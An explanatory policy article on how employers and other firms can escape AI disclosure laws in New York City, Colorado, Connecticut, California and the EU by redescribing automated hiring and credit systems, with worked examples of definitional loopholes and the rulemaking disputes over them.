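# How Firms Avoid AI Disclosure Rules by Relabeling Automated Systems

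## What AI disclosure rules require and why their wording decides who must comply

AI disclosure rules are laws that require an organization to reveal that it uses an automated system on people, and sometimes to explain how the system works. The organization may have to inform the person being assessed, the public, or a government agency. Many of these rules cover decisions about work, housing, credit, insurance and health care, where people who receive an unfavorable decision can rarely see how it was made.

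The obligation these rules impose is a disclosure duty, and the legal wording that determines whether it applies is its trigger. In most cases, the firm decides for itself whether its software fits the definition, and it usually tells nobody what it concluded. This self-assessed coverage makes the wording unusually important. A firm can sometimes escape the duty by relabeling, which means describing its software differently while the software keeps doing the same thing to the same people. Relabeling works only because the duty depends on a description.

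### Four kinds of duty

The most familiar duty is to notify the affected person. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a deployer (the firm that uses a system, not the developer that builds or sells it) must give clear notice before a covered system influences a decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The duty starts on January 1, 2027, and a prominent link on the application page satisfies it. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in it within thirty days. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires a more detailed notice before an employment decision. The notice must be in writing and give the tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it will process.

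New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates, unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. In a worked example in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), for a ratio of 0.979. For Black applicants measured against white applicants, the ratio is 0.84. The law requires employers to publish these ratios but not to act on them, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability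 and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the law among seven laws and bills that require audits of algorithms, and puts its maximum penalty at $1,500 per instance.

The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database in which developers register the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Who must register has already been disputed. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act, it sought to exempt from registration systems that nominally fall in a high-risk area but do only minor or procedural work, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

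The last kind of disclosure is a statement on an official form. American employers must file advance notice of mass layoffs under statutes known as WARN Acts. According to the National Law Review, New York's form has included a checkbox since March 2025 for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. Connecticut has required a similar statement since October 1, 2026, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. California's requirement starts in July 2027, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

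### The three-part trigger

These duties differ, but whether each applies depends on what the technology is, what role it plays in the decision, and how much the decision matters. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), joins the elements of its definition with the word "AND" in capitals. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the Colorado law with California's new privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day. Both use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT) but define it differently.

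| Law | Technology | Role | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI | Substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making | Hiring or promotion, including screening |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Computation on personal data that yields an output such as a score | Materially influences the decision | A "consequential decision" on education, work, housing, finance, insurance, health care or public benefits |
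| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Computation on personal data that yields an output such as a score | Is a substantial factor, one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" | Hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and terms of employment |
| California, ADMT regulations | Computation on personal information | Substantially replaces human decision-making | A "significant decision" on finance, housing, education, work or health care |

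California's layoff statute has the same three parts. It requires the extra information when AI "or other automated technology" (the technology) causes, "in whole or in substantial part" (the role), a mass layoff, relocation or termination (the stakes), according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions.

The disclosure duty applies only if all three parts are met, so a firm can defeat the state's case by showing that one is not. Suppose a firm's lawyer thinks each part is 80% likely to apply, and suppose, unrealistically, that the three judgments are independent. The chance that the duty applies is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, even though each part is likely to apply on its own. A firm that would rather not disclose can put all its effort into the weakest part.

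Most laws also limit which organizations or jobs they cover. California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's law has no size exemption and covers nonprofits. New York City's law applies only to jobs and employment agencies with a connection to the city. Relabeling helps firms much less with these limits, since revenue and office addresses are matters of record.

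### One tool, three arguments

An employer might receive 1,000 applications for five openings and use software to score each one from 0 to 100. A recruiter opens only the 50 applications with the highest scores and hires five of those applicants. About 95% of the 995 rejected applicants are therefore rejected on the score alone, but a human chose everyone who was hired. Much of the argument over disclosure is about which of these two facts determines whether a law applies.

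If the vendor trained the software on records of past hires, the employer would have little basis for arguing that the technology isn't covered. If a personnel manager instead chose the keywords and decided how many points each was worth, the employer could argue that the tool falls outside New York City's definition, which requires that a computer at least partly identify the inputs or their weights. That argument would fail in Colorado or Connecticut, where computation that produces a score is enough.

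The employer would argue that the software's role was only to rank the applications and that the recruiter made the choices. That may be true of the 50 applications she read, since she may have ignored the scores, but it is hard to see what else could have decided the 950 she didn't read. California's test depends on whether a human was really involved, which gives an employer there an obvious argument, so the same tool could be covered in Colorado but not in California.

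The stakes look like the hardest part to contest, because hiring appears in all four laws. The employer would have to argue that sorting applications is not yet hiring. New York City rejects that argument because its law covers screening at any stage. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives the example of an employer that needs an audit for a tool that only screens résumés and schedules interviews. Colorado exempts "administrative routing" and "workflow management", but only where they do not materially influence who is selected, and a cut-off at rank 50 would be hard to present as either.

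The employer could, however, avoid New York City's audit and notice duties by running the same software over 1,000 résumés already on file and inviting the best 50 to apply. The department counts people as candidates only if they have applied for a specific position. The 950 people passed over would still not know that software had screened them.

### Why lawmakers narrow the definitions

Some limits in these laws serve to exclude ordinary software rather than to favor industry. Without its exceptions, Colorado's definition of ADMT covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. That would include a spreadsheet that averages three interviewers' marks. The legislature therefore excluded calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and use no machine learning. Connecticut instead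 exempts spreadsheets and similar software only insofar as they do not make or materially influence an employment decision. This exempts the ordinary spreadsheet, but a tool that ranks people is not exempt merely because it is a spreadsheet.

Cost is the other main reason. After years of negotiation, Colorado's law replaced an earlier statute that never took effect. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, critics said the earlier version would burden companies heavily, and many in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid the state. In New York, an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *Proposed AI Disclosure Under New York's WARN Act* complained that the layoff question added to an already complex notice, with no guidance on how to present the information. An early version of California's layoff bill would have required 90 days' notice of any technological displacement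 affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, and a separate report when AI led a firm to stop hiring. The version that passed only adds some details to a notice that employers already had to give. In Europe, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic.

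The cost argument is stronger for some duties than for others. A yearly independent audit is a real expense, and there is a decent case for requiring it only for tools that matter. A link on an application page costs very little, so cost is a much weaker reason for a narrow trigger for Colorado's first notice. Raposo's complaint is about all the obligations on high-risk systems, and disclosure is a small part of those.

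A better argument against broad triggers for notices that are easy to post is that people stop learning anything from them. If every employer that uses a spreadsheet in hiring must post a notice, every job advertisement will carry one, and applicants can no longer use it to tell an employer that ranks people by machine from one that adds up interview marks. A narrower trigger would make the notice worth reading if it still covers the tools that matter.

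Regulators may also narrow a definition in one draft and widen part of it in the next. New York City's department revised its definition of an AEDT in December 2022 "to ensure greater focus", then widened its description of the technology after another round of comments. Employers, vendors, law firms and advocacy organizations had all submitted comments.

### Four reasons for a missing disclosure

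An applicant who finds no notice from the employer with 1,000 applications cannot tell why it is missing. The employer may not use scoring software, or it may have stopped relying on the scores, which is a real change of practice rather than evasion. It may use the software but honestly doubt that the law covers it. It may have relabeled the tool, or it may know that it owes a notice and have decided not to give one.

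The texts leave plenty of room for honest doubt about who must comply. Connecticut's notice duty falls on an employer who "deploys" a tool on or after October 1, 2027, and the act defines deploying as putting a tool into use. Whether that includes an employer who switched the software on in September 2027 and kept it running can be argued in good faith either way. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney whom Giella interviewed, says of the layoff forms that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

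A firm that is unsure whether the law covers its tool and a firm that relabels the tool to avoid the law can produce the same legal memo, so they have to be told apart by their conduct. It counts against a firm if it changed its description of the tool when the law came in but didn't change the tool, or if it sells the tool to clients as a ranking engine but describes it to regulators as a filing aid. Having asked the regulator whether the law applies counts in its favor. Nearly all of this evidence is held by the firm itself.

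An outsider can infer little from New York's layoff form alone. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Giella suggests that either AI is not driving layoffs or employers are not reporting the reason accurately. Employers might report inaccurately because they are unsure what the law requires, because they have relabeled their systems, or because they are ignoring the law. Guidance helps employers who are unsure but not those ignoring the law, for whom inspections and fines are the obvious remedy. Neither remedy does much about an employer whose relabeling puts its system outside the rule's wording, since that employer has broken no rule.

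Complaints from the public are a weak substitute for inspection. New York City accepts them, but it asks complainants for the tool's name and type, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either.

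## Claiming that the software is not AI

An employer can argue that its software is not the kind of technology a disclosure rule covers, without discussing its recruiters' role or the importance of the decision. How well this argument works depends on how the law defines the technology, and the European Union and Colorado define it in nearly opposite ways. Under the EU's AI Act, coverage depends on how a system came to produce its outputs, so the Act can cover one program but not another that ranks applicants identically. Colorado covers almost any computation on personal data that helps someone make a decision about a person, except for a list of excluded software.

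### The EU's seven elements

Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system must be machine-based and built to work with some autonomy, and it may also adapt once it is in use. For explicit or implicit objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very few systems.

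"Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum and biological computers. The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs typed-in data but works out the result by itself is autonomous enough. Adaptiveness, the ability to keep learning while in use, is optional because the definition uses the word "may" for it. Objectives can be written into the code or implicit in the system's behavior. Outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and one of the Commission's own examples of a recommendation is a candidate to hire. The last element, influence on an environment, includes influence on data flows. A spreadsheet that adds up interview marks and sorts the candidates arguably meets all six of these.

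That leaves inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software" and from systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The Commission counts two families of technique as inference. Machine learning systems derive their models from data, while logic- and knowledge-based systems draw conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded.

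The inference the definition requires can take place while developers are building the system. The Commission applies the definition across a system's whole life and does not require every element to be present throughout. A firm therefore can't escape the definition by pointing out that its model was trained once, in 2024, and has used the same weights since.

The second family of techniques, knowledge-based AI, is hard to distinguish from software that is excluded because people define its rules, since experts who encode rules are doing the same thing. The Commission's prominent example of knowledge-based AI is the early medical expert system, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge. The same guidelines later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ. The Commission also lists search methods among the AI techniques but excludes a chess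 program that searches through possible moves. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) finds no obvious logic underlying the examples and says the Commission magnified a contradiction already in the recital.

### What the Commission leaves out, and why

The Commission excludes four groups of systems because, in its view, they have little capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their own output. The easiest exclusion to accept is basic data processing, which is software that follows fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage of its life. Examples are a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending what to sell. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, such as those in the chess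 program.

Simple prediction systems are the third group. The definition excludes a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, and one that predicts how long a customer complaint will take from the average of past complaints. These examples are harmless, but the Commission draws a much wider rule from them, excluding every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Read literally, this rule would exempt a hiring model from the Act because it predicts no better than a simple average.

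The fourth group, systems for improving mathematical optimization, has caused the most argument because the passage mentions linear and logistic regression. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of facts about a person, and lenders have used it for decades to estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. The Commission concedes that the excluded models can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

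The sentence can be read in two ways. It could exclude anything built on logistic regression from the Act, or only software that speeds up an optimization method, with regression as an example of such a method. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* lists regression among the excluded systems. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, also reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, and had done so in response to a request.

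The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes the narrower reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) points to a later paragraph, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a system run faster with adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression that decides who is eligible for public benefits makes the second kind of adjustment, so in ICCL's view the Act covers it. ICCL also objects to the Commission's reasons, since neither a method's age nor its performance affects whether it infers.

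ICCL's reading fits the rest of the document better. The Commission's examples of excluded optimization are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, neither of which involves judging a person. Its description of machine learning also covers any system that learns from labeled examples, as a regression fitted to past loans or hires does. But the sentence about regression is so badly written that a firm could rely on the other reading in good faith.

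The exclusions can be defended on the grounds that Recital 12 obliged the Commission to separate AI from simpler software, and that firms need some idea of where the line runs. Data Protection Report expected firms to welcome the suggestion that regression might fall outside the definition. But the Act already limits its obligations mainly to prohibited, high-risk and certain other specified uses, and the Commission itself notes that the vast majority of AI systems face none. A shop's sales forecast would have nothing to disclose even if it counted as AI. The exclusions therefore make the most difference when firms use simple methods on people in sensitive areas, where the case for an exclusion is weakest.

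The European Commission approved this text as a draft on February 6, 2025, and formally adopted it on July 29, 2025, without removing the passages that ICCL had criticized. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission promises in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update them in light of practical experience.

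### Colorado's list of exceptions

Colorado's SB 26-189 has no inference test, so it limits which technology it covers mostly through exceptions. It excludes fourteen kinds of technology by name. Most are basic infrastructure, such as firewalls, web hosting, data storage and spam filters, but the list also includes calculators, databases and spreadsheets, which an employer could plausibly use to sort applicants.

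The act puts conditions on the spreadsheet exclusion, concerning human analysis and machine learning, but it excludes "calculators" and "databases" without conditions or definitions. In a sense, a web form that adds up points is a calculator, and a recruitment system that stores applications and sorts them by score is a database. A court might well reject both descriptions, since the same section names scores and rankings as outputs that make a technology ADMT. But an employer deciding for itself whether the act applies doesn't have to persuade a court first.

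The state's regulator, the Colorado Department of Law, has so far kept the statute's definition of ADMT, adding nothing to it in its August 2026 *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*.

Two further exclusions depend on how people use the software. One covers tools that summarize or organize information. The other covers general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, if a usage policy forbids using them for such decisions.

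### Turning a model into a checklist

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applications for five openings fitted a logistic regression to its records of past hires. The model scores each applicant by adding up the weights in the middle column below. The figures are invented. A manager who would rather not call it a model divides each weight by 0.3, rounds to the nearest whole number, and calls the result a checklist.

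| Fact about the applicant | Fitted weight | Checklist points |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of relevant experience, up to ten | 0.29 | 1 |
| Has used the firm's main software | 1.16 | 4 |
| Professional certificate | 0.93 | 3 |
| Relevant degree | 0.57 | 2 |
| Gap in employment of more than a year | −0.64 | −2 |

The rounding never reverses the order of two applicants. One point on the checklist represents 0.3 on the model's scale. The rounding errors are at most 0.10 for experience (0.01 for each of ten years), 0.04 each for the software and the employment gap, and 0.03 each for the certificate and the degree. Together, they can shift one applicant relative to another by at most 0.24. Since this is less than 0.3, anyone who leads by even one point on the checklist also leads in the model. The checklist loses only the model's ordering of applicants with equal points.

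Experience can take eleven values and the other four facts are yes or no, so there are 11 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 176 possible combinations. Nine of them score 16 points or more. If the 1,000 real applicants are spread evenly over the 176 combinations, about 51 people reach 16 points. The fitted model ranks these same people highest, so the recruiter opens the same applications as before and leaves the same 949 or so unread.

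The next table applies the technology part of each definition, and only that part, to both versions.

| Definition | Fitted model | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Disputed, because of the passage on regression | Probably outside if a person chose the points; arguable if they came from the model |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered | Covered if a computer helped to set the weights; otherwise outside |
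| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered, unless it counts as an excluded spreadsheet or calculator |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | Covered | Covered |
| California, ADMT regulations | Covered | Covered |

In the EU and New York City, whether the rules cover the checklist depends on where its points came from. The European Commission excludes basic data processing only if no learning took place at any stage, and here a regression produced the points. The employer would reply that the checklist is a separate system and that the regression was only research. An outsider who saw only the points could not tell whether a computer had fitted them or a personnel manager had made them up.

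In Colorado, where the points came from matters less than which program adds them up. If the employer's recruitment software adds them, the act applies. If a spreadsheet adds them, the checklist uses no machine learning once someone has typed in the points, so the dispute is over whether the spreadsheet requires human analysis. The recruiter analyzes the applications she opens, but nobody analyzes the rest, and the state seems to have the better case for those applicants. Connecticut avoids this dispute because, as described earlier, its spreadsheet exemption excludes spreadsheets that materially influence an employment decision.

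Colorado's record-keeping rule doesn't help much with this. A deployer must keep, for three years, records that demonstrate compliance, but the act defines a deployer as someone who deploys covered ADMT. An employer that has concluded that its checklist isn't ADMT will therefore believe that it isn't a deployer and has no duty under the act to keep the regression that would prove otherwise.

An employer might also switch to a checklist for good reasons. A rejected applicant can understand five lines of points far more easily than a regression, and a manager can spot a questionable item, such as the penalty for an employment gap. But applicants can understand the checklist only if they see it, and the employer doesn't have to show it to them where it falls outside the definition.

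### The request to exempt cut-off rules

Business groups have asked Colorado to explicitly exempt such tools from the law. In September 2026, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the Department of Law, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, for a list of technologies that would not generally count as materially influencing a decision. Its suggestions included "deterministic systems implementing predefined human criteria" and threshold-based eligibility checks. The comment also complained that Colorado's definitions are broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU's data protection law, and could cover ordinary business activity.

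By late October the request had grown. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the department to confirm that if-then cut-off rules are not covered ADMT "in the first instance", arguing that such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". The department's interim draft presumes influence in many cases, but by Crenshaw's account it already accepts a consistently applied hard cut-off as evidence against the presumption. The Chamber's proposal would remove the need for an employer with a cut-off to produce evidence that the rule existed and that it applied the rule to everyone.

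The argument from discretion is weaker than it sounds, because a fitted regression exercises no discretion either. It gives the same applicant the same score every time, as do many far more complicated models once they are trained. With any of these tools, the people who chose the data, the items and the cut-off exercised the discretion. Limiting the exemption to if-then rules doesn't narrow it much, because anyone can write the whole regression above as 176 such rules, one for each combination.

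The Chamber has a better case for a plain eligibility check. If a hospital's software rejects applicants for a nursing post who have no nursing license, the applicants already know the rule, and a clerk would apply the same one. They would learn almost nothing from a notice that software did the checking. The Chamber's phrase "pre-set human criteria" might limit the exemption to cases like this, if "human" means that a person set the criteria without fitting them to data. But "human" could equally mean that a person approved the criteria, in which case the checklist qualifies.

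Consumer groups want stricter rules. In July, EPIC, CFA, and Fairplay (2026) urged the department to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" that the act's wording may create. After the October hearing, EPIC, a privacy group, said it had testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

### Tools that only summarize

The checklist works because the regression had five inputs. An employer whose language model reads whole résumés and cover letters couldn't reduce the model to a short list of points without changing which applicants get through. In Colorado, that employer would more likely rely on the exclusion for a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review".

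Suppose a language model writes a three-line summary of each of 1,000 job applicants, without scoring or ranking them. A recruiter reads the summaries and opens 50 applications. One applicant ran a restaurant for six years but described it modestly, and the summary includes the words "limited management experience". The recruiter does not open that application, probably because of the summary.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) includes an "other inference" among the outputs that can give rise to the presumption of influence, and defines it as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" that the software reaches. "Limited" is surely a characterization. But under both versions of the test in the August notice, the output of a summarizing tool cannot materially influence a decision, because the test applies only to ADMT and the tool isn't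 ADMT. The first question is therefore whether the tool falls within the exclusion, and if it does, the effect of its summaries is never considered.

The act has a stricter version of the same exclusion elsewhere. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes the use of ADMT to summarize or organize information, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The exclusion from the definition of ADMT has the word "solely" instead of that condition, so the state would have to argue that a tool that characterizes people does more than summarize. The employer could answer that every summary characterizes to some extent because it leaves things out. The state's position would be stronger if the software also ordered the summaries by merit. The employer might call that organizing, but it is a ranking, and the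 act's definition of ADMT includes rankings among the outputs.

In its September comment, the Chamber asked the department to confirm that general-purpose AI tools for summarizing, translating, drafting or organizing do not trigger the act when a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. That reading would settle the question in the employer's favor. It would be reasonable for a tool that translates a cover letter accurately, but it would also mean that the restaurant manager is owed no notice, even though the software wrote the only description of her that anyone read.

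### Whether the name changes how people judge a system

A firm that is legally required to post a notice can also gain from choosing a milder word for its software. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker, Feldkamp et al., 2022) describes two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, that varied the name for automated decision systems to test whether the term matters to laypeople. The name affected how complex people thought a system was, as well as evaluations such as trust. The paper warns that organizations could therefore choose terms strategically.

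These results predate the release of ChatGPT. Far fewer people had used a product labeled AI then, so the effect of each word may be different now. The studies also measured only opinions and did not test whether applicants who read "automated system" are less likely than those who read "AI" to ask for an explanation or a human review. That behavior would matter more for disclosure.

Colorado's draft rules leave firms some choice in how they describe their systems. Notices must be accurate and must not mislead, but in one of the department's examples of an adequate disclosure, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it used "an automated system to produce a score". An employer whose system is a large language model could truthfully use the same words.

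## Claiming that the software only assists the decision

An employer may accept that its software is a type of technology the law covers but argue that a person made the decision and the software only assisted. New York City's and Colorado's laws both extend to software that assists decisions, but they use different tests. New York City's test compares the weight given to the software's score with the weight given to each other criterion. Colorado's law applies if the software's output materially influenced the decision, and the state's regulator has spent much of 2026 working out how an employer could show that it didn't.

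### New York City's three cases

Local Law 144 covers software whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The statute does not define how much assistance is substantial. On an ordinary reading, a score that settles close cases would probably qualify, and so might one that a recruiter always checks but sometimes overrides.

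The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase to three cases in the rule it adopted in 2023. An employer's use of a score counts only if the employer

- relies on the score alone and considers nothing else (sole reliance);
- combines the score with other criteria and gives it more weight than any of them (heaviest criterion); or
- uses the score to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment (overruling).

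An employer whose practice fits none of these does not have to get an audit or give notice, even if the score makes up nearly half of every applicant's total.

The rule has one advantage over the statute. Employers and inspectors can check a written formula against it in a minute, whereas the word "substantially" alone would have left cautious employers paying for audits they might not need. But the check only works if the weights in a formula reflect how much each criterion matters, which they often don't.

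### How a score counted at 49% escapes

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by combining a software score with an interviewer's rating, both on a scale from 0 to 100. If the software counts for 49% and the interview for 51%, the interview is the most heavily weighted criterion. The next table shows what happens when the employer divides the total weight differently.

| Weight of the software | Other criteria | Is the software the heaviest criterion? |
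|---|---|---|
| 49% | Interview 51% | No |
| 50% | Interview 50% | No, because the weights are equal |
| 49% | Interview 26%, work sample 25% | Yes |
| 34% | Interview 33%, references 33% | Yes |
| Two scores at 40% each | Interview 20% | No, if each score is a separate criterion |

A software score worth 34% can bring an employer under the law, while one worth 50% does not. An employer that uses an interview and a work sample could combine them into a single "human assessment" worth 51%. No applicant's total would change, but the employer would no longer need an audit. With the two scores at 40%, software supplies 80% of the total, yet neither score outweighs the other. The rule doesn't settle whether they count as a single output, though the department might well treat them as one, particularly if they come from the same product.

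The stated weights are also a poor guide to which criterion determines the ranking. Suppose the interviewer rates everyone between 70 and 80, while the software's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the interview counts for 51% of the total, it can separate two applicants by at most 5.1 points, while the software can separate them by up to 49. An applicant who leads by 11 points on the software's score will finish ahead regardless of the interview ratings. About 80% of pairs of applicants have software scores at least that far apart.

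A rejected applicant might answer that this is overruling. If the interviewer gives one applicant 80 and another 70, and the software gives them 50 and 90, their totals are 65.3 and 79.8, so the software has reversed the interviewer's ranking. The employer would reply that the interviewer's rating was only an input, and that there was no conclusion to overrule until the formula produced one. The employer probably has the better reading. Almost any score with real weight will sometimes reverse the order that the other criteria would give, so the applicant's reading would make the heaviest-criterion test almost redundant.

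Some employers have no formula for how much the software's score counts. A recruiter who sees the score while reading an application gives it some weight, but she doesn't record how much and may not know. Whether the score outweighed everything else is then a matter of opinion, and the employer's opinion determines whether an audit takes place.

The employer with 1,000 applications for five openings would find it harder to claim that its software only assists the decision. Its recruiter opens only the 50 applications with the highest scores, so it judges the other 950 by score alone, which is sole reliance. To avoid the rule, the employer could have her glance at all 1,000 and give each a rating that counts for 51%. At 30 seconds each, this would take a little over eight hours. If her ratings clustered as the interviewer's did above, the software would still choose most of the 50. The rule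 sets no minimum standard for the other criteria, so these quick ratings could be enough to spare the employer the yearly audit.

The Colorado Department of Law evidently expects disclosure from an employer in a similar position. In its example of an adequate disclosure, the employer says that the automated score was "equally weighted" with the interviewers' scores, and the department treats the software as covered by the law. In New York City, an employer that gave the two scores equal weight could say that its software was not the most heavily weighted criterion and send no notice.

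### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's 2024 statute, which the legislature replaced before it took effect, applied to AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. Under its loose definition, a system's output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Almost any score that a recruiter sees could alter an outcome, so the argument that software only assisted would rarely have succeeded under this statute.

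SB 26-189 instead covers technology that an organization uses to "materially influence" a decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* discusses the proposal that introduced this wording and calls it a higher bar than the old one. An output must meet two conditions. It must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. The act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

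The main change is that an output must now have affected the decision, whereas before it only had to be capable of doing so. A score on the recruiter's screen can always change her mind, but it is much harder to establish whether it did for one applicant, and the employer is far better placed than the applicant to find out. Almost any software that helps someone decide can be ADMT, so material influence is the limiting factor, as Zweifel-Keegan points out.

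The act permits the attorney general to make the test more precise through rules on material influence that contain "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators".

### The two standards of August 2026

Business groups wanted those rules. In July, before there was a draft, SIFMA (2026), the trade association for securities firms, complained that the act leaves "non-de minimis" undefined. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from an association of technology companies, warned that firms acting in good faith could reach very different conclusions about whether the act covers them. The warning is fair, because two employers with the same software and recruiting process could honestly disagree about whether a score "affects the outcome".

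On August 11, the Colorado Department of Law published two possible standards and asked the public to choose. Both contain the same rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats the software as influential unless the employer shows otherwise. The presumption applies to an output that narrows the options, sets a threshold, or produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference, if

- the output is about the individual whom the decision concerns;
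- the decision-maker reviewed it, or somebody used it to screen what the decision-maker saw; and
- it is "consistent with the outcome".

Requiring the output to be about an individual addresses one of CCIA's worries. CCIA had described software that forecasts a need for 40 workers on a shift. Such a forecast constrains later decisions about who works, but it isn't about anyone in particular, so the presumption would not apply.

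The standards differ in what counts as de minimis and in how an employer can rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A de minimis factor | Has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" | Is "not a substantial factor" |
| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may be de minimis if they played a "significantly larger role" |
| Evidence for the employer | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never saw it, decided against it, or applied some other documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis |

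Byte Back (2026), a law blog, concluded that the standards differ mainly in how hard the presumption is to rebut, and that Standard 2 looked easier for employers to satisfy. For example, suppose a recruiter reads a borderline application carefully, can't decide, sees a score of 31 out of 100 and rejects the applicant. She had the authority and knowledge to decide, and she reviewed substantial information, some of which will support a rejection in a borderline case. The employer therefore has every kind of evidence listed under Standard 2, even though the score was the deciding factor. It has none of the kinds listed under Standard 1, because she saw the score before she made up her mind and then followed it.

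The state could still argue under Standard 2 that a score that decides a close case is a substantial factor. But it would have to learn that the score had decided the case, probably from the recruiter, and the employer's records would contain plenty of evidence of a conscientious review.

Standard 1 lists as evidence for the employer that the decision-maker "did not view the ADMT output". An employer could cite this if its software sent the recruiter a list of 50 applicants without their scores, since she would never see the output that removed the other 950. The employer would probably lose, because the presumption expressly covers outputs that screen what a decision-maker sees. The department could have prevented the argument by limiting that item to outputs that nobody used for screening.

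Standard 1 matches the statute more closely. The act excludes "incidental" and "trivial" uses, and Standard 1 uses both words. Standard 2 treats a factor that is more than trivial but less than substantial as de minimis, although lawyers normally reserve that term for trifles. It also brings back the phrase "substantial factor" without its 2024 definition, under which almost any score that a recruiter consulted would count. The most specific guidance left is the comparison with factors that played a "significantly larger role", which helps the employer. In favor of Standard 2, the legislature seems to have wanted a narrower law than the one it replaced, and the new requirement that an output affect the outcome is further evidence of that.

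### Who wanted which standard

According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice would determine whether the law covers some of employers' most common recruiting tools.

Lenders and securities firms asked for Standard 2. AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, wrote that Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output in a credit decision as material, even when independent factors drove the result. Its members have less reason to worry than this suggests, because the act accepts the notices that federal law already requires of creditors if those notices also include the information Colorado requires.

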